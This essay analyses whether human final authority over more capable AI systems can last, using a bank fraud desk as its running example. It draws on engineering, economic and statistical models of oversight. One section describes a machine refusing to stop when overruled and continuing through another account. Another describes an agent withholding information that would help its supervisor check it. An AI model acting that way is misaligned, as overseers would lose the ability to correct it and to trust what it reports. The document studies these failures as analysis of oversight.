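# Human Final Authority over a More Capable AI Partner: Who Decides in a Human-Machine Crew, and Whether It Lasts

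## What final authority means in a human-machine crew

A human-machine crew is one or more people and an AI system working on the same task, with a person formally in charge. Banks, hospitals, armed forces and software companies run such crews. The machine usually works faster than the person and does most of the analysis, but the person makes the final decision. Researchers in engineering, psychology, economics, philosophy and law have asked what this authority means in practice and whether it can last as the machines improve.

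Suppose a bank's fraud desk uses an AI system that compares 300 suspicious card payments an hour with the customers' histories and recommends releasing or holding each one. The bank's rules require one employee, the *operator*, to sign off each recommendation before the payment moves. She has *final authority*, which is the right to approve, change or stop a decision after all other members of the crew have given their input. She *overrules* the machine when she replaces or blocks what it recommends or is doing. *Deference* is the machine leaving the decision to her even though it may well have the technical means to hold a payment without her.

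At three hundred payments an hour, she has twelve seconds for each. If a proper look at a file takes two minutes, she can examine thirty files in the hour and has to approve the other 270 without a proper look or let the queue grow. The rules give her *formal authority*, which is the right to decide under a rule, contract or law. *Real authority* is effective control over what the crew decides, whoever holds the formal right, and she has very little of it over nine payments in ten. Economists worked out this distinction for bosses with better-informed subordinates.

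How much this matters depends partly on the *capability gap*, meaning how far the machine exceeds the operator in speed, knowledge and accuracy on the crew's task. On the fraud desk, the gap in speed is enormous. The gap in accuracy might be small, and she might catch frauds the machine misses while it catches many she would miss. If so, the two together can do better than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity*. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own better judgment, works against this.

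### Who does which part of the work

Engineers have described such divisions of labour for half a century. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely steered underwater vehicles, ranks the possible splits between operator and computer on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person works unaided. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to stop it before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only when its own program selects the case for reporting. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

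The scale has a single dimension, so giving the computer more control always leaves the person with less. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A radar system might gather and analyse information with almost no help but leave the choice of action entirely to a person.

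The fraud desk operator appears to have little part in the decision when we divide the work into the four stages. The machine does the gathering by pulling the customer's records, and the analysis by computing how far the payment departs from the customer's habits. It then recommends a hold, and when the operator has only twelve seconds, that recommendation is in practice the choice. She keeps the last stage, the click that places the hold. This desk sits at level 5 on the older scale, but so would a desk where the operator phones the customer and reads the account history before looking at the machine's suggestion. The level shows who triggers the action, but we need the stages to find out what she knows when she triggers it.

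The early stages carry a good deal of power. If the system never retrieved the customer's call from the airport to say she was travelling, the operator will not find it on the screen, however long she looks. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes this point about research teams that include AI agents: whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right to approve it. The paper also treats authority as specific to an action. The rights to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect and stop are separate, and a member of the crew may hold one without the others. A "critic" agent, for example, may find a flaw in an experiment but have no right to halt it. The paper counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks,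 and genuinely override the recommendation or pass it up the line. The operator's approval does not meet this test, because she cannot inspect the evidence and objections in twelve seconds.

### Approval, veto and review afterwards

Levels 5, 6 and 7 of the old scale describe three arrangements that organisations choose between in practice, and they place very different demands on the operator.

Under *approval before action*, the machine acts only after the operator agrees. This means that nothing happens without her consent, but also that customers wait at tills until she decides. Her workload rises with the machine's output. At two minutes a file, 300 recommendations an hour require ten hours of examination every hour, so the bank must hire ten operators, slow the machine down, or accept approvals given without examination. She also has to know enough to judge every case, including the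 dull ones.

A *veto* reverses the default, so the machine acts unless the operator stops it. (Stopping it is also called a veto.) Suppose the system announces that it will hold a payment and does so sixty seconds later. The operator now needs time only for the cases she doubts, but she has to be at the screen when the minute starts, and she has to know which of the 300 to doubt. Very likely the screen sorts them by the system's own estimate of its uncertainty. That helps her find the cases the system rates as doubtful, but it puts a confident mistake at the bottom of the list.

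In after-the-fact review, the machine acts first and the operator checks the results later. She can choose when to review, check only a sample, and look for patterns that no single file would reveal. She needs good records and enough understanding of the system to work out why it acted as it did. Whether she still has final authority depends on what she can undo. The bank can release a wrongly held payment the next morning, but it may never recover money that the system let through to a thief. Zheng and colleagues accordingly allow broad delegation for routine, reversible actions and want stronger authorisation for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

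All three arrangements assume that there are separate decisions to review. That assumption is harder to make for AI agents, which plan and carry out long sequences of steps by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined agent that runs a research leader's correspondence. It drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each item, she does her old job plus an extra step. If she reviews only the overall pattern once a month, she will miss the commitments she cares about, such as keeping a student's unpublished work confidential. The paper proposes that she exercise authority mainly before the agent starts, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her, and that she revise the document after inspecting what happened. The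 reasoning goes back to Sheridan's description of a supervisor's job as planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. Automation limits monitoring the most, so the supervisor does more of the work before and after it.

That seems right about where an operator's effort can still count. But it changes her authority, because she now sets a policy and decides only the individual cases the agent hands back, and the agent has to recognise those cases correctly. Baum and colleagues themselves include failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection among the ways the scheme can break down.

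### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers came to the same problem through autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no settled account of what the phrase meant. McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*, use it broadly to mean human participation that contributes meaningfully to decisions and outcomes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a stricter account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start by observing that presence in the loop is not enough, since a person can be present with too little information or too few options to influence anything. They quote a description of the extreme case, a human "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

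They set two necessary conditions. The first is *tracking*: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, even when many layers of software separate the person from the effect. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error. Researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A fraud system could fail the same way by holding payments made abroad because most of the fraud in its training data happened abroad. The bank's reason for holding a payment is that someone is robbing the customer, but this system would also hold an honest traveller's payment.

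The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person answerable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails this condition because no one person understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing can also lead to an earlier decision, as with a drunk driver who could not control the car but chose to drink. On the fraud desk, it might well lead past the operator to the manager who set the pace at 300 an hour.

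Meaningful human control in this sense differs from the operator's final authority. The reasons that the system tracks need not be hers. They may belong to designers, legislators or the head of the fraud department, so the desk could satisfy both conditions while the operator approves everything unread. An operator can also have final authority without meaningful human control, if she has a working stop button and is willing to press it but nobody in the building understands the system. Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable because of that control.

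### Stability, and three ways to lose authority

An operator may have real authority today because the machine is mediocre and she catches its mistakes. Final authority is *stable* if the operator keeps her real authority as the capability gap grows. Stability depends partly on the machine's *corrigibility*, its disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. A corrigible system stops when the operator tells it to, even if its own analysis favours continuing.

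Final authority can fail in the person, the organisation or the machine. In *erosion*, the operator keeps the right to decide but no longer examines what she approves. For example, she clicks "approve" 300 times an hour and has not opened a file since the spring. In *reassignment*, an organisation or a rule gives the decision to the machine, as when the bank drops the sign-off and lets the system hold payments by itself. In *refusal*, the machine does not comply when someone overrules it or tells it to stop. For example, the operator tells the system to stop, but it goes on holding payments through another account.

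The three ways of losing final authority differ in how easy they are to notice. Reassignment usually leaves a paper trail, since somebody has to change a rule or a contract. Erosion can leave the approval log unchanged, still showing 300 signatures an hour. Refusal comes to light only when a person tries to overrule the machine, so if the operator has stopped objecting, there is no evidence of whether the machine would obey her. One loss can also make another more likely, because a manager who finds no overrulings in a year of logs has little reason to keep paying someone to sign.

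Whether the operator's authority is stable is a question of fact about who controls the outcome, and answering it doesn't settle whether she ought to keep that authority. If the machine is the better judge of fraud, reassigning her authority may leave the bank's customers safer.

### The capability gap in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by "time horizon", the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that a model completes with 50% probability. In January METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The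 Information, gives the headline results as a horizon of about one human work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. METR also spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, an estimate based on their own beliefs, gathered through informal polls and interviews. Human researchers at Anthropic remained in control of the work.

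The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Tenfold increases also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with mechanical scoring, and that data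 from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work.

METR's own results suggest a similar unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worst where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' advantage is therefore largest on work that a computer can mark, and people still do better on some questions of judgment. But the operator has difficulty getting to those questions in time. A model fails half of its attempts at the edge of its time horizon, and an operator who has no automatic test and can check a week-long task only by redoing it needs a week to check it.

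## Economic models: why the better-informed partner comes to decide

An operator who can check a machine's work only by redoing it will not check everything. Economists' standard model of how much she will check comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which describes firms. The paper starts from the observation that shareholders have little control over their board and that top executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. The model also fits a human-machine crew fairly well, because its results depend on who knows what and how hard it is to find out.

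### Aghion and Tirole's model

A *principal* has the formal right to decide, and an *agent* works for her. They can carry out one of several projects or do nothing, which is worth zero to both. Each has a favourite project, but at the start neither knows which project is which. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.

On the fraud desk, the operator is the principal and the machine is the agent. When an account looks odd, the desk can freeze it, block one merchant, phone the customer, or do nothing. Freezing the wrong account could strand an honest customer abroad, so an operator who knows nothing about the case would rather do nothing than pick an action at random.

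Both parties spend effort on finding out. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. This costs her g(E), which rises ever more steeply as E grows. The agent becomes informed with probability e, at a cost of its own. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's choices serve her. (In the simplest version it is the probability that both favour the same project.) If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is therefore:

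U = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

An uninformed principal approves whatever the agent proposes. She may refuse, but the proposal is worth αB to her on average, while refusing gets her zero and choosing for herself risks disaster. So the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, though it has no formal authority.

When the principal becomes informed, she gains B but gives up the eαB she could have expected from just signing. She therefore increases her effort until the net gain equals the cost of a little more checking, g′(E):

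(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

She checks less when the agent is informed more often, and less when its choices suit her better. A better machine does both.

The agent has a matching condition, (1 − E)b = g′(e), where g is the agent's cost function and b is the value it gets from its favourite project. The agent makes less effort when the principal is more likely to overrule it. This matters a great deal for human subordinates, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager cannot stifle subordinates' initiative. A machine presumably doesn't make less effort when an operator overrules it, so in a crew we can treat e as a number that the machine's developers set.

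### A worked example

Let the full benefit B be 1 and the cost of checking be E²/2. The condition becomes E = 1 − αe. The table compares a weaker machine with a stronger one.

| | Weaker machine | Stronger machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the machine is informed (e) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Share of the operator's benefit its choice delivers (α) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Operator is informed and decides | 55% | 6% |
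| Machine's proposal goes through unexamined | 22.5% | 93% |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | 22.5% | 1% |
| Operator's payoff after the cost of checking | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The stronger machine in effect decides 93% of the cases without anyone breaking a rule, and the operator is better off. If α is the chance that both favour the same action, she would have chosen differently in only about one in twenty of the cases the machine decides. In this model, letting her authority erode is her best choice, so urging her to be more diligent means asking her to act against her interests.

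The 55% for the weaker machine is probably too high, because it assumes that operator and machine investigate at the same time. A fraud desk operator usually sees the recommendation first. In Aghion and Tirole's sequential version, the principal investigates only once a proposal arrives, so her effort no longer depends on e, and E = 1 − α. She would then become informed about 10% of the weaker machine's proposals and 5% of the stronger one's. Even the weaker machine, which has nothing to propose half the time, would get most of its proposals through.

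Overload makes this worse. If the operator oversees ten of the weaker machines at once and her cost depends on her total effort, the 55% falls to 5.5% for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose a decision yields a steady benefit until it goes out of date, and the operator forgoes that benefit while she investigates. If she takes two minutes on average to find the answer, with the same chance of success at every moment, and α is 0.95, Aghion and Tirole's formula implies that she should sign without investigating whenever the decision stays useful for less than 38 minutes.

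An uninformed principal can sometimes still exert control. Aghion and Tirole note that if some possible projects would harm her and the agent can prove which ones they are, she can refuse to sign until the agent has ruled them out. The bank could demand evidence that a freeze won't strand a traveller. This works only if the operator can verify the evidence easily.

*AI as Strategist* starts from a different formal theory and reaches the related result that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is superior, presumably because people follow it there anyway.

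### Beliefs that nobody tests

The weak point is α, because the operator decides how much effort to make based on what she believes α is. The less she checks, the less she learns about whether that belief is right.

Suppose she believes that the stronger machine's α is 0.95 when it is really 0.6. She becomes informed in 6% of cases when she should do so in 41%, and her payoff is 0.62 instead of the 0.94 she expects. She should notice an error this large quickly. In every hundred cases, she learns the truth about six and would disagree with the machine in two or three of them, when she expected fewer than one disagreement in three hundred cases.

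A smaller error can stay hidden for much longer. To tell an α of 0.90 from one of 0.95 with reasonable confidence, she needs about 150 checked cases, or about 2,500 decisions at her rate of checking. The fraud desk makes that many in a day or so. A crew that makes one large decision a week would need nearly fifty years, and the machine will have changed many times by then.

This arithmetic assumes that her checks are a fair sample. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies a supervisor whose checks are not a fair sample. In its example, a machine recommends whether to perform a biopsy, and the supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only if she goes ahead with the biopsy. The paper shows that she may never settle whether the machine is better than she is, and so keep regularly overruling it. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that it is better.

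*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continuously adjust an AI's delegated authority by Bayesian learning, updating their estimate of the system as evidence arrives. That should help, but the evidence has to include cases that the operator would otherwise approve without checking, so someone has to fund checks that individually look like a waste of time.

### Leaving a person in charge so that she pays attention

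In Aghion and Tirole's model the operator is the boss, but in most organisations she is an employee with preferences of her own. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) therefore makes the organisation the principal and the person its agent. The AI exerts no effort and finds the organisation's preferred option with probability q. The organisation then chooses whether the person or the AI gets final authority.

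Let h be the probability that the person becomes informed. Here α is the share of the organisation's benefit B that her favourite option delivers, and β is the share of her own benefit b that the organisation's favourite delivers. The organisation's payoff is hαB + (1 − h)qB if she has authority, and qB + (1 − q)hαB if the AI has it. She chooses her effort by one of two conditions:

- With the person in charge: (1 − βq)b = g′(h)
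- With the AI in charge: (1 − q)b = g′(h)

Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she is in charge as when the AI is. When the AI is in charge, her effort counts only if the AI finds nothing. A more reliable AI reduces her effort in both cases.

For example, if B = b = 1, the effort cost is h²/2, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and q = 0.6, she becomes informed 70% of the time when she is in charge and 40% when the AI is. The organisation's expected payoff is 0.81 if she decides and 0.74 if the AI does, so it should leave the decision to her. In Miller's (2020) article for Stanford's business school, Athey says a firm might want to do this "even if the AI can make a better decision than the human".

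This reason for human authority no longer holds once the AI is good enough. In the example, the organisation does better with the AI in charge once q passes 0.875. More generally, Athey and colleagues show that AI authority is always optimal once q reaches α. At that point, a firm that had kept its operator in charge only to keep her attentive would give the decision to the AI.

Their more surprising result is that a less reliable AI can be the better choice. In the same example, the organisation would get 0.86 with an AI with q = 0.1 and 0.90 with no AI, because the person would make full effort without one. They even find that a biased AI is better in some cases, because the person dislikes its choices and works harder to keep it from deciding. Miller's article illustrates the risk with a hiring manager who prefers applicants who look like him. An unbiased AI might lead him to read every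 application, but he would be looking for reasons to hire the person he already wanted.

The case for a worse AI depends heavily on how hard people work without one. In the example above, the person working alone finds the answer every time. If b is 0.6 instead, so that she finds it 60% of the time, the organisation gets 0.54 without AI and 0.73 with the 60% AI and the person in charge, so the AI is worth having. Giving the AI authority would yield 0.69, so leaving her in charge is still better.

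Dell'Acqua tested the idea in a field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave them a perfect AI, a good one, a poorer one or none, telling them which kind they had. He had the candidates' real mathematics scores, so he could check the recruiters' judgments. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the poorer one. They also spent less time on each résumé and accepted the AI's recommended candidate more often. The model predicts these results. But the effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who did worse than novices when given better AI, and a theory about effort alone does not obviously explain that.

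### When checking is the scarce resource

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the employee's decision in more detail. A worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or accept the AI's result unchecked. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. If that rate falls from 35% to 5%, the same amount of checking finds a seventh as many errors, so a worker must be seven times as good at spotting them before it is worth starting to check.

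In the model, a small change in the AI or in a worker's own skill can also switch her between delegating nothing and delegating everything, because her payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates. The switch is less abrupt if delegation itself becomes more burdensome as she does more of it. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to their employer, while those who are bad at it can become less valuable as the AI improves, because they delegate too much. Overestimating the AI makes this worse. None of the main results requires automation bias or any other irrationality.

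Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician reading chest X-rays. Of 38 cases, she was fully correct on 17 (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with the AI, while the AI alone was fully correct on 14 (36.8%). They rightly present this as a way of fitting the model to data, not as validation of the theory.

An employer could pay people to check the AI's work, but according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Bastani and Cachon show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI accuracy improves. Money also does not remove the limit on the hours available for checking. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

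In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because checking takes human time and feedback is slow. The gap between these costs leaves work that machines can do but people cannot afford to check. They expect firms to deploy such work unchecked, because each firm keeps the gain while others bear much of the risk.

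They also call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, dynamically unstable. Firms automate the junior jobs in which people used to learn enough to become checkers, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for their replacements. If this is right, the capability gap widens both because the machines improve and because fewer people can judge them.

Much of this depends on verification staying expensive. Some of it is now cheap because computers can test code and check formal proofs. Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. That worry is serious mainly where no mechanical test exists. Firms also don't necessarily check too little. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners pay for both AI capacity and verification, and a small coordinated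 cut in verification would raise welfare if firms share no common risk. But moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare in that model whether or not extra verification alone would.

### Habit, fatigue and a machine that shapes beliefs

The operator in these models weighs costs and benefits afresh in every case. She forms no habits, so approving 299 payments in a row doesn't change how she looks at the next one. Her attention also doesn't fade over a shift, though Huang and colleagues cap the worker's time and mental effort, which leads her to check less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley showing that the vigilance needed for monitoring decays. Habit and fatigue probably make real operators check less than the models predict. Professional pride may have the opposite effect, since some people check because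 they think it is their job.

A larger omission is that the operator's beliefs about the machine come mostly from the machine itself. The machine may also control which options she sees, as in the research teams that Zheng and colleagues describe. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that this control can give the machine real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Aghion and Tirole let the agent choose whether to hand over information that would make the principal's checking cheaper. The agent gains from doing so only if β, here the share of its own benefit that it gets from the principal's favourite project, is greater than e, the probability that it is informed. If β is 0.8, an agent that is informed half the time will help her check, but one that is informed 99% of the time will not, because it expects to get its own way if she stays ignorant. An agent with its own preferences thus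 has less reason to help the principal check as it becomes better informed. The model assumes those preferences, so it is not evidence about whether an AI system has any. Even this agent can only withhold information or make suggestions. It cannot change what the principal wants or make her overestimate α.

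## Statistical models: when a human veto improves the decisions

An operator who checks every case carefully can still make the crew's decisions worse, because she will sometimes overrule the machine when it is right. Whether her veto helps depends on how many of the machine's errors she corrects and how many new ones she adds.

### The break-even point

Suppose the machine is right in 95% of cases, and the operator spots half of its errors and replaces 80% of those with the correct answer. In an hour of 300 payments, the machine makes 15 errors and she corrects six. But each time she overrules one of the 285 correct recommendations, she turns a right decision into a wrong one. Her veto therefore improves the crew's decisions only if she overrules fewer than six correct recommendations an hour, or about 2.1% of them.

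In general, let p be the machine's accuracy, s the share of its errors that she spots, r the share of those that she replaces correctly, and f the share of its correct answers that she overrules. The veto helps if:

f < (1 − p)sr / p

With a machine that is right 99.5% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.2%. She has one or two errors an hour to find, and if she wrongly overrules the machine three times in a five-hour shift, she cancels out the benefit of all her corrections.

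With either machine, she breaks even when about 56% of her objections concern real errors. Because real errors are scarce, reaching that share requires her to be about 24 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one with the 95% machine, and about 250 times as likely with the 99.5% machine.

She could respond by objecting only when she is very sure. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick faint signals out of noise, lets us estimate what she would gain. The estimate assumes that each case gives her an impression of how wrong the machine looks, and that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If she had just been breaking even with the 95% machine, setting her threshold for objecting as well as possible would add about seven correct decisions per thousand. With the 99.5% machine, her best threshold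 would let more than 95% of its errors through and add one correct decision in about 12,000. Her veto would thus add about eighty times fewer correct decisions, although errors are only ten times rarer. She would add even fewer if the remaining errors were harder to see than the old ones, which this estimate assumes they are not.

Real people don't set their thresholds this well. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied a similar model to ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases a person disagreed with an AI that was right, and the person adopted its answer in only 34% of those cases. In 13% of cases a person disagreed with an AI that was wrong, and the person kept the correct answer in 80% of those. Giving people the final say therefore corrected about 10 AI errors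 per hundred cases and introduced about 14 new errors, compared with accepting every AI answer. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a larger loss in lie detection, where people who saw the verdicts of a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decides when they disagree. This beat the usual arrangement by about 4.5 percentage points but required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person corrected the AI in about six cases in a hundred and wrongly overruled it in about six others, so on average the scheme did about as well as the AI alone.

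### Errors that both partners make

How many errors the operator can catch depends partly on whether she and the machine go wrong on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that choose between a person's answer and a machine's by looking at how confident each of them is. They argue that such a rule can beat the better partner only if:

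ρ < ρ*

Here ρ is the correlation between the two partners' errors, and ρ* is a critical value that depends on how accurate the partners are. If ρ is 0, the operator is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong, and if it is 1, they fail on the same cases. According to the paper, the gain grows with the square root of the difference between the partners' metacognitive sensitivities, meaning how well each partner's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

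In 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2 points where the correlation was below the critical value. Above it, the gain was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A meta-analysis of 106 studies found that teams often fail to beat their best member, and Guo and colleagues think shared training data and similar habits of thought explain why.

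The general idea is sound, but the paper's formulas do not apply to a crew with a large capability gap. The simple version, in which ρ* roughly equals the partners' accuracy, holds only for equal partners who do little better than guessing. The formula for the minimum gain fails for a strong machine. If the machine errs in 5% of cases and the sensitivities differ by 1, the formula gives a minimum gain of about 20 points, but only 5 points of error can be removed.

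Suppose the machine is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and the operator, working alone, in 80%. If their errors are uncorrelated, she is right and the machine wrong in 4 cases out of 100, and the reverse happens in 19. She is right in only about one disagreement in six, so she should overrule the machine only when she has further evidence that it is wrong in that case. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, she is right and the machine wrong in only 1.4 cases out of 100. At a correlation of about 0.46, she makes every error the machine makes, so her veto can't correct any of them, however well she knows her own limits.

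### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator can also go wrong by using good evidence that the machine has already used. Suppose the fraud system weighs a payment's foreign origin against the customer's travel history and recommends release. The operator sees the foreign address, treats it as a new reason for suspicion, and holds the payment. Economists use the term *correlation neglect* for treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence.

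Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI that each estimate some quantity from a collection of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Let H be the amount of information in the person's clues, A the amount in the AI's, and P the amount that anyone would have beforehand. (Technically these are precisions, the inverse of the variance of an estimate.) A person who knows the overlap and allows for it correctly never makes the estimate worse. One who ignores it beats the AI working alone only if:

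2λA(P + A) < H(P + H + A)

The left side grows with the square of A, while the right side grows only in proportion to A. So if there is any overlap, a sufficiently well-informed AI will do better without her.

For example, let P and H both be 1 and the overlap a quarter. When the AI has twice the operator's information, the crew's average squared error is 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the AI alone. When it has four times her information, the errors are 0.22 for the crew and 0.20 for the AI alone. The AI alone becomes more accurate than the crew when it has about 2.6 times her information. At four times, the AI already has every clue she has, so even an operator who allowed perfectly for the overlap could only match its accuracy.

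Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. This assumes the AI can keep acquiring clues. If it can't access half of what the operator knows, such as the tone of a customer's voice on the telephone, and everything it can access amounts to five times her information, the overlap is 10%. The switch to automation would then come at 5.7 times her information, which the AI can never reach. This supports giving operators access to information the AI can't access, though the case weakens if the bank starts feeding the telephone calls into the system.

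Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and add the operator's trust, β, which is 1 if she gives the machine's evidence full weight. Their most striking result is that a more capable AI can make the team less accurate. This can happen to an operator who ignores overlap if:

λ > 1 − β/2

An operator who fully trusts the machine may decide less accurately with it than alone if she already has more than half of its evidence. This happens only while the machine has less than a third of her capability, and the loss is small. With 90% overlap in evidence, an operator who is right 76% of the time by herself drops to about 75% at worst. Once the machine is the stronger partner, the crew improves as the machine does, but the machine alone eventually becomes more accurate than the crew. With 50% overlap,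 this happens when the machine has 1.6 times the operator's capability, or 1.4 times if she gives its evidence only half its proper weight.

Kong and colleagues also analyzed data from people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The people and the AI together were right 85.1% of the time, and the AI alone 88.4%. Double-counting was probably not the main reason the AI did better alone, because the estimated overlap was only about 7% and the data ruled out that people ignored it completely. People gave the AI about a quarter of the weight they should have. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right reached 87.7%. It followthe AI in 92% of disagreements, while people had followed it in 70%. With a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the people, who could read the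 AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

To know which side of these thresholds its desk is on, a bank needs records of both the operator's and the machine's conclusions on the same cases. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, without such joint data, no method of combining two sets of predictions is guaranteed to outperform both, except under restrictive conditions.

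### Rare and grave failures

Accuracy counts every error equally, but an operator may be worth having for the sake of one disaster she prevents. Suppose a wrongful overruling costs 1 and happens in 1% of cases, while the machine fails gravely once in 10,000 cases. Over 10,000 cases, or about 33 hours on the fraud desk, the operator's wrongful overrulings cost 100. If she catches one grave failure in ten, and catching it averts the whole loss, her veto pays when the loss exceeds 1,000. If she catches half, it pays above 200. With g for the frequency of grave failures and L for the loss from one of them, and with f now counted over all cases, the condition is:

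L > f / (gs)

A 1% rate of wrongful overruling is well above the 0.2% that the operator could afford with the 99.5% machine, so this veto may lower the crew's accuracy and still be worth its cost. But an operator who has every right to stop the machine and never notices a grave failure costs 100 and saves nothing. Detection therefore matters more than the formal right. (The sum assumes that everyone agrees on what a failure is, which leaves out the argument for keeping a veto over a machine whose values nobody can verify.)

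Greater suspicion doesn't necessarily help. If she raises her detection from 10% to 50% by objecting five times as often to everything, the veto still improves the decisions only above 1,000. She has to get better at telling failures from ordinary cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, notes that this ability depends on whether the signs of trouble are accessible to her, observable and timely, and on her attention and training.

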